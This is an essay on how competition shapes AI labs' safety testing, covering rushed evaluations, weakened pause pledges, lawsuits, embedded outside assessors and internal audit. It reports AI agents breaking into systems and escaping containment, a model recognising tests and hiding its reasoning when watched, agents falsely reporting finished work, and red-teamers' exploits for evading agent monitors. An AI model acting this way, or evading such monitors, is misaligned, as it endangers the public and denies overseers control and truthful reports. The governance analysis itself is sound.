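OpenAI's own representative confirmed that it compressed the tests, so the evidence for that is strong. The claim that it did so to upstage Google rests on anonymous, second-hand evidence, although the dates fit. A week of testing can miss dangerous capabilities. A year later, in a Financial Times report on shorter testing, a person familiar with GPT-4's testing said that some were discovered only two months in, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

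### Fewer people and less computing power

Two former OpenAI employees have said that safety work there was short of time or resources. Jan Leike, who helped lead the Superalignment team, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch. He wrote in a series of posts that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. William Saunders, a research engineer who left in February 2024, told an interviewer that he had seen a pattern of safety work being rushed to meet shipping dates.

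Both men had inside knowledge of OpenAI. But Leike's team studied how to control much more capable future systems, so its shortage of computing power doesn't show that the staff who tested models for release were also short of it. OpenAI later moved the team's work to other parts of the company.

Other pressures have also increased spending on safety. OpenAI voluntarily took on a large expense when it adopted monitoring after the break-in at Hugging Face. The size of that expense also shows how much a company could save by leaving monitoring out.

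### What the company decides to test

A company can save time without shortening any test by deciding that its rules don't cover a particular danger or model. OpenAI's documents show which dangers and models it excluded, but readers have to infer why.

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion as a category of severe risk, but the 2025 version removed it. OpenAI said the framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the risks from persuasion did not fit its criteria, which include that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. The company said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules, which ban using its tools for political campaigning, and by investigating influence operations.

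That is a fair reading of the criteria, since political manipulation usually works slowly and through many channels. But persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o scored above "low". After April 2025, a model with the same result would not have needed a formal finding on persuasion before launch.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. The 2025 framework lets OpenAI decide which models count as frontier models and which launches are major enough for it to publish results.

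The company's case was reasonable on capability, because it already had stronger reasoning models, but weaker on behaviour. A less capable model can still be more willing than its predecessor to deceive users or follow harmful instructions, and developers were going to build products on this one.

### Late and missing reports

| Model | First public access | First safety report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | System card on 8 August 2024, 87 days later |
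| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as an experimental version | Short model card in mid-April 2025, about three weeks later |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card, but some safety scores on a public OpenAI page from May 2025 |

Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it in March. It treated that release as experimental and made the model generally available in June. People were already using the model in March, so the risk to them began then. Outside researchers complained that the first model card lacked detail and did not mention the company's Frontier Safety Framework.

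When a company publishes a safety report after a model's launch, the dates show that the report was late but are only weak evidence of why. Staff may have finished testing before the launch and needed several more weeks to write up the results, especially if they were already working on the next model. Whatever the reason, the report comes too late for outsiders to use it to object before the launch.

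### Rules that change when rivals move

OpenAI's 2025 framework says openly that competition could change its safeguards. Under a clause on marginal risk, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then make the change only if it:

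- judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) paraphrases this as a rule that OpenAI might "have to" cut corners if someone else does, and puts the paraphrase in quotation marks. The framework contains no such sentence, and the paraphrase omits all three conditions.

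The conditions help, but they still allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI requires safeguards that stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 40%. OpenAI could lower its own requirement to 45% and still be more protective. It could argue that this adds little risk because attackers would use the rival's model anyway. A third company could then make the same argument. The clause keeps OpenAI's safeguards stronger than those of the least careful developer, but it also lets that developer influence how far OpenAI can lower them. OpenAI is not publicly known to have used the clause.

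Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its policy's commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. A footnote in the 2024 version had allowed for lower safeguards if a rival had already created the danger. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

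Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to bind only the company while competitors advanced quickly. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

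Companies need to be able to revise rules they wrote early and with little evidence. Karnofsky (2024), who later joined Anthropic, argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that companies should treat such commitments as first attempts and improve them with experience. He suggested that critics look less at how rigorous a policy is and more at how often a company revises it and whether it settles the open questions.

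His argument works well for a threshold that turned out to be badly defined. It is less convincing for the pause pledge, which was most valuable when keeping it would hurt. This is the clearest public evidence that competition weakens safety rules, because Anthropic named competition as a reason. The argument might still be correct, since a pause by one company could leave the world no safer, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether that judgement is sincere or just convenient.

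### When executives go ahead anyway

OpenAI's account of its April 2025 GPT-4o update is still the best evidence of a company overruling its testers, but it doesn't mention a deadline or a competitor. 80,000 Hours claims that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. The model recognised tests about half the time and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

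An inconclusive result isn't advice against launching, and OpenAI also had other evidence, including its tests of the safeguards. But if testers can't reach a conclusion, someone has to decide whether that counts against the launch.

In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Florida makes the more serious allegation that OpenAI and Altman suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT. However, no public document shows the SAG advising against a launch that then went ahead.

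### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His office alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Bonta blamed the alleged failures on a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

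The state also alleges that OpenAI kept testing more powerful models despite evidence that its security could not reliably contain them. Agents allegedly reached foreign government databases of sensitive health information and gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's critical systems, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The state claims in its lawsuit that OpenAI misled consumers about how safely it tested its models and created a public nuisance. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the state wants payment for the violations and a court order requiring safe testing and development.

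OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem. He said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He added that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which reports his statement, notes that no court has tested the allegations. Although Pusateri described the company's effort as transparent, the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages.

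OpenAI has acknowledged the attack and the lack of monitoring. It blames the lack of monitoring on underestimating the model, while Bonta blames the company's priorities. The public evidence fits either explanation, and both could be true. The cost of monitoring gives OpenAI a possible motive, but the state would need evidence such as an internal message or schedule showing that staff left monitoring out to save time or money. A lawsuit is one of the few ways such a document might become public.

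### Boeing's survey of its own approvers

No AI company appears to have published a survey of how often its evaluators feel pressured to approve a model. Boeing ran a similar survey of employees in a comparable position. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets them approve parts of Boeing's aircraft on the agency's behalf, while Boeing continues to pay them.

Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, a few months before the FAA certified the 737 MAX. Of those who answered, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. A US House committee published the figures in its 2020 report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

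The survey measured what people perceived, so it can't show how many approvals the pressure changed. It did not separate the MAX from Boeing's other aircraft or connect pressure to the flight-control system involved in the crashes. Employees with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, though frightened employees may have been less likely. The two percentages also don't show what share of people both felt pressure and feared reporting it, which could be anywhere from zero to 29%.

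Even with these limits, the second figure is a warning to any company that uses complaints to measure pressure. If more than a quarter of approvers worry about reporting that they were pressured, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that there is no pressure.

Boeing later reorganised how it managed these employees. In 2024 an expert panel convened by the FAA found that the change had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. OpenAI's leadership has similar power over the SAG, whose members it appoints to one-year terms. AI evaluators also usually lack the formal duty to a regulator that gave Boeing's approvers at least some grounds for refusing a manager.

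### Delays that companies accepted

Companies have also delayed models at some cost. In July 2025 OpenAI was about to release its first open-weight language model in years when Altman announced a delay for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. OpenAI released the models on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. Before the release, it had fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version did not reach its High capability threshold.

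This delay came before any known harm, while testing could still change the outcome. Safety may not have been the only reason for the wait, because Altman had already postponed the model in June, citing an unexpected research result.

The delays of 2026 were larger, apart from the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which stopped a release rather than training.

| Company and date | What it delayed | Length | What came before | Stated cost |
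|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Release of its open-weight models | About three weeks | No known incident | None given |
| Anthropic, February to June 2026 | Release of Mythos | About four months | No known incident | "A significant chunk" of a lead of several months |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks, with the largest run held longer | The Hugging Face break-in | Delays to research, and about 20% more computing for monitored work |
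| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training reached the internet | A "real competitive cost", with no figure |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic | "Costly delays", with no figure |

OpenAI's two training pauses were mostly reactive. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI wrote that it had paused in September to do safety and security work, but it left out the incident that came first. According to TechCrunch's reporting, as relayed by the Greek outlet Infocom, an agent had gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task, exposing users' images. The monitors caught the incident quickly, so the new checks probably limited the harm but did not prevent it.

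OpenAI may also have paused too late in July. AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models behind the Hugging Face attack might already have crossed into the category that required a temporary halt under OpenAI's own policy. If they were right, OpenAI should have found this through its process before the agents did any damage. OpenAI made its Critical finding in September, about a different model.

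Anthropic's delay looks more like a precaution. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company acted "proactively" rather than in response to an incident or a credible concern about one, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens already moved, and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

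But the decision came four months after Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests, an episode listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. By then OpenAI, Google and Meta had reported similar incidents. Anthropic may not have been reacting to a particular failure, but it had seen several over the summer.

Outsiders can do little to check the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches newsletter, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides when the work is good enough. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

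The newsletter also notes that Anthropic kept shipping products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. These accounts are compatible if the pause covers only some of the newest models, as Tech Trenches describes it. Customers would then notice little in November but would get the next model late.

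Anthropic's shares rose by 7% to 9% on the day it announced the delay, depending on the report. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* gives the higher figure. The rise suggests that investors were not alarmed, but it isn't good evidence that the delay did no commercial harm, because an index provider was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares.

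A six-week delay could still matter. Amodei said that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up about half of it.

### Commercial reasons to test well

Commercial pressure can also favour testing. Amodei says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic recruited joined because of a responsible practice at the company, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Other companies then become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

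Lawsuits are another reason, because defending them takes money and management time whatever the courts decide. Reuters reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. The company also faces more than 30 suits over a mass shooting in British Columbia. OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and said it had strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards.

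These incentives work best for faults that customers notice and dislike. A business that pays for a coding agent will complain if the agent falsely reports that it finished a task, so its developer has a commercial reason to test for that. Customers are less likely to complain about a chatbot that flatters them. They may never notice that a model would help a stranger make a pathogen, and most of the people harmed wouldn't be customers. Companies therefore have the least commercial reason to test for some of the worst harms.

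### Why a company might rush when it would rather not

According to 80,000 Hours, each week a company waits, its rivals can win over its customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first, even if everyone agrees that slowing down would be safer.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Companies A and B are about to launch similar models, and each can either test for two more months or rush. The market will bring in 20 billion dollars of profit, which they split equally if they launch at the same time. If only one rushes, it gets 14 billion and the other gets 6 billion. Each rushed launch also risks an accident that damages trust in the whole industry, at an expected cost of 3 billion to each company.

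| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 3, B gets 11 |
| A rushes | A gets 11, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B tests, A gets 10 by testing and 11 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by rushing. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both rush and get 4 each, although they would have got 10 each if both had tested. The table leaves out the harm to everyone else.

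A fairly small penalty changes the result. If rushing always carries a penalty of 2, a company that rushes gets 9 against a careful rival and 2 against a careless one. A company that tests gets 10 and 3, respectively, so both companies test. Any expected penalty above 1 is enough. If an inspector catches only half of rushed launches, the fine has to be more than 2.

Now suppose the penalty comes from customers, who leave a careless company only if they can switch to a careful one. A company that rushes while its rival tests gets 9, less than it would get by testing too. If both rush, customers have no careful company to switch to, so each company still gets 4, while a company that tested alone would get only 3. Each company therefore does best by doing what the other does. In this case, the companies need reliable information about each other but may not need fines.

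OpenAI describes its own position similarly, saying it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. The delays of 2026 suggest that real companies don't always face the incentives in the first table, since some waited without any promise that their rivals would do the same. Real competition involves many launches and more than two companies, which gives each company a reputation to protect and more chances to respond to the others.

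### Proposals for shared standards

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could collectively agree to limit how fast capability grows each year, with the backing of a new international organisation. Little came of the proposal, and OpenAI and its rivals have since released several more generations of models.

Amodei revived the idea in September 2026. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law is presumably one obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to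 slow down can look like an agreement to restrict supply.

On 30 November both companies published more detailed plans. OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and asked that developers show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. The proposal built on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

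To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. For a text of N pieces, where the model gave probability p to each piece that actually came next, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N pieces)

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and doesn't saturate as quickly as an exam score, and developers can track it throughout pre-training.

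A perplexity limit has serious weaknesses as a common rule, however. Two companies will get different numbers if they use different texts or split words differently. According to Infocom, Pachocki acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable through later training while its perplexity stayed within the limit.

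Anthropic put more emphasis on law. Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent testers with the power to block a model, embedded evaluators, and safety standards that companies must meet before they train or deploy more capable models. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period on its own.

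A waiting period that applies to every company would address the problem in the payoff table, because none could gain by skipping it. A voluntary one would not, which may be why Anthropic's own wait is so much shorter than the one it recommends for all. An American law would not cover developers abroad, so Amodei proposes combining it with stricter controls on chip exports to China, whose models he estimates are six to 12 months behind.

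Critics object to the plan for different reasons. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). thezvi supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that the tests and risk reports would constrain a company determined to game them. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety research and that the company decides which research qualifies.

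Anthropic had also circulated a draft bill in Congress that covered less than Amodei's essay. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes the company's explanation that some of the ideas on pacing were too new to write as legislation. He was not persuaded and took the draft as a sign that Anthropic would settle for too little.

OpenAI's plan doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. The company published its models' perplexity over time as a first step, but it calculated the figures on its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A rival deciding whether it was safe to wait would have to trust OpenAI's account of its own lead.

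## Outside assessors, audits and legal duties

Rivals would not have to take OpenAI's word that it is ahead if an outsider had seen the evidence and could publish their conclusion, and the same is true of a claim that a model is safe. An internal reviewer may know the model well and judge it honestly, but the company pays the reviewer and decides what to publish, so readers can't tell whether the verdict was written under pressure. An outsider is easier to believe if they have seen the same evidence, lose nothing if the launch is delayed, and can publish findings the company doesn't like.

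### Testing, compliance and adequacy

Outsiders can test a model, check whether the company followed its own procedure, or judge whether the procedure is good enough.

A tester mainly needs access to the model, while an assessor checking compliance needs records that show, for example, which checkpoint staff tested, what they told the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and who approved the launch and when. To judge the procedure itself, the assessor must also understand evaluations well enough to see what could go wrong even if everyone followed the rules.

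OpenAI appears to have followed its usual process for the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so a compliance check might have found nothing wrong. An assessor judging whether the process itself was adequate could have pointed out that it didn't include a test for sycophancy before release.

Most outside work on AI models has been testing, but in 2025 METR also reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk (METR, 2025). METR received the unredacted report, written answers, and a draft review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and it interviewed key employees. An outsider who has the internal team's draft can check whether its warnings were kept in the published version.

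METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed companies instead of individual models, on a schedule that doesn't depend on launches. Each company gave METR its most capable internal model and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. An assessment like this can cover a model that is never released to the public. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

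### A three-week trial at OpenAI

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with access to some of its internal systems. OpenAI tried this arrangement from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, each sent one researcher. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI escorted them on site and supplied their devices, which never left the premises.

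The two researchers attacked the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to get past security limits and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

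METR's *Updates* page lists a similar exercise at Anthropic, published in March 2026, in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. At both companies, one or two outsiders found new faults within three weeks, good evidence that this kind of access is useful.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

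### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for the first phase of a larger programme. In a post quoted by thezvi, the company offered them some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

| Assessor | What it examines | Stated length | What it can publish |
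|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Not stated | Findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after post-training | Six weeks | Findings, but no results about internal-only models |
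| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Not stated | Findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo has four claims to assess: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during staff use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Specific claims make the work easier to check. For example, a single confirmed attempt in the logs of staff use would refute the third claim.

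Apollo will see code, datasets and training-run records that include rewards and any available reasoning, and it can query intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable.

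METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI and METR have tentatively agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors but have not settled its scope. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the current work is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment that METR proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents.

Most of this work is testing. Transluce comes closest to judging the procedure, because it assesses whether OpenAI's tests are good and cover enough. Transluce and OpenAI also plan an eight-week follow-up in early 2027, which would cover how test results inform release decisions. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, though thezvi considers such checks an evaluator's primary function.

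### Talking to staff

OpenAI chooses which employees may speak to Apollo, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it in conversation unless it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager dropped her caveat from a launch report. Apollo could look for the original report, if its agreed access covers that, or ask OpenAI to confirm her account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it couldn't repeat the allegation.

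The reason for this rule is that an employee may be mistaken or may have only heard a rumour. Requiring assessors to tell the company about anyone who approaches them unexpectedly is harder to defend. The engineer in the example is the person assessors most need to hear from when checking compliance, and she may not come forward if her employer will know.

### The pledge of employee-level access

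On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access. Critics say the November agreements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes. She said that only two of the four seem really allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages.

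Shortly before the announcement, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. Another, Mikita Balesni, wrote that outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left. When he asked colleagues why such talks were necessary after Altman's public commitment, nobody had a good answer. All three have a grievance against OpenAI, but they saw some of the arrangements from inside, and the published terms support their main point.

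OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can ask the company for a statement about things they learn informally. OpenAI may well deepen these relationships, but a plan to move towards employee-level access later is not what Altman promised.

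Outside access carries a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public systems, though it believed they reached no sensitive information. Companies also fear that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. These concerns help explain why companies use supervised devices and limit copying, but restricting whom an assessor may talk to does much less to protect secrets.

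### What Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic has gone further on its own commitment than OpenAI has. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models are off limits.

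| | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Four agreed claims, on specific models and dates | Risks, incidents and the company's practices |
| Contact with staff | People OpenAI has approved | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues |
| Can the company block a finding? | No, but it can restrict the evidence and the use of staff accounts | No |
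| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Narrowly defined categories |
| Can the assessor criticise a redaction? | It can explain the effect on its conclusions | It can challenge the redaction publicly |

UA.News reports that Anthropic has granted six METR researchers employee-level access. METR's scope includes Anthropic's practices, so it can check compliance as well as test models.

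METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators and decides who belongs in each. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, does narrow reviews and needs permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get much larger teams and that six people can't audit a frontier lab. Six people can't read everything, but they may not need to if they can choose what to read. Suppose agents break a rule in one job out of 1,000, and assessors read 2,000 job records picked at random. Their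 chance of seeing at least one violation is 1 − 0.999^2,000, or about 86%. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance falls to about 18%. A small team can therefore find common problems but will miss many rare ones. The calculation doesn't apply if the company picks the records.

The bank comparison fails mainly because METR has no legal power over Anthropic, which invited it in. A bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors, and its regulator can punish it.

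### Redactions and an unwelcome finding

Two METR reports on Anthropic, both from 5 November, show that an outsider can establish a lot, though readers may be able to check little of it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the work began before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

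METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. His argument is serious but also convenient for a company with competitors. METR could at least list important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know where they are relying on its judgement.

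The other report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was a compliance check. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She said that, on her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed.

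An internal reviewer could have reached the same view, but the public might never have heard it. However, the outside review came nearly four months after the date it assessed. A review that late can affect a company's next decision but not the one under review.

### Who chooses the assessors

METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though the companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Goodfire's independence is less clear because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire declined, according to a report in The Information relayed by thezvi.

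Even an evaluator with no financial interest in a company depends on it for the next invitation. METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post before publication. In October, Reuters reported (via NDTV) that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible. METR has asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. Even on those terms, a company could decline to invite back an evaluator whose report it disliked, unless a regulator appointed the evaluator.

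### Internal audit

Large companies in other industries also employ internal auditors to check the work of the staff who oversee risk. The "three lines model" of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, divides responsibility for risk among those who run the work, those who oversee its risks, and internal auditors who examine both. The auditors report to the board, so the managers they audit should not be able to suppress their findings.

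| Line | Job | Who fits it at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First | Run the work and manage its risks | Research and product teams, and engineers who build and operate safeguards |
| Second | Advise on risk, and challenge the people who run the work | The SAG, and legal and compliance staff |
| Third | Audit the other two and report to the board | No team named in the *Frontier Governance Framework* |

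Evaluation staff are hard to classify. A team is doing operating work when it runs a test and reports the score, but it is overseeing risk when it argues that a launch team has read too much into that score. It cannot credibly audit its own test in either role.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes legal and compliance reviews, outside audits of information security, and a yearly assessment of the framework itself. If OpenAI finds it has broken the EU Code of Practice, it will write a plan to correct the breach, but it doesn't assign an internal audit team to look for such breaches in safety testing.

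The main argument for internal audit is that auditors could follow a warning through the whole handover. An auditor might pick ten recent launches, choose one important caveat from each tester's notes, and check whether it reached the executive who approved the launch. If four of the ten hadn't, the board would learn where they were dropped. Outside assessors on a four-month engagement with a fixed scope can't easily do this, and neither the SAG nor the launch team is well placed to audit its own work.

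The main argument against such audits is that auditors may check only the paperwork. Few auditors have the technical knowledge to judge whether testers pushed a model hard enough. They might confirm only that a Capabilities Report exists and has the right signatures, and a clean audit would then make a weak test look stronger. Many banks had all three lines of defence before the 2008 financial crisis and still took disastrous risks.

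This is a good objection to using internal audit to judge whether tests are adequate, but a much weaker one to using it to check compliance, which mostly involves checking records. Anthropic's May 2025 policy drew a similar distinction. It provided for an outside review, about once a year, that was meant to check whether the company had followed its main procedures, not to judge the outcomes.

### What the laws require

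Embedded assessors and internal auditors work at a company's invitation. Laws can require some of the same checks, but most laws passed so far require documents instead.

| Law or commitment | In effect | What it mainly requires | Could it stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Tests and documents | Yes, the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
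| EU Code of Practice | Since 2025, for companies that sign | Tests, a model report and assigned responsibilities | Only if the company itself finds the risk unacceptable |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Documents | No, but the state can seek penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Documents | No, but the state can seek penalties |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | An audit | Not through the audit alone |
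| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Independent assessment, by voluntary pledge | No |

### The European rules

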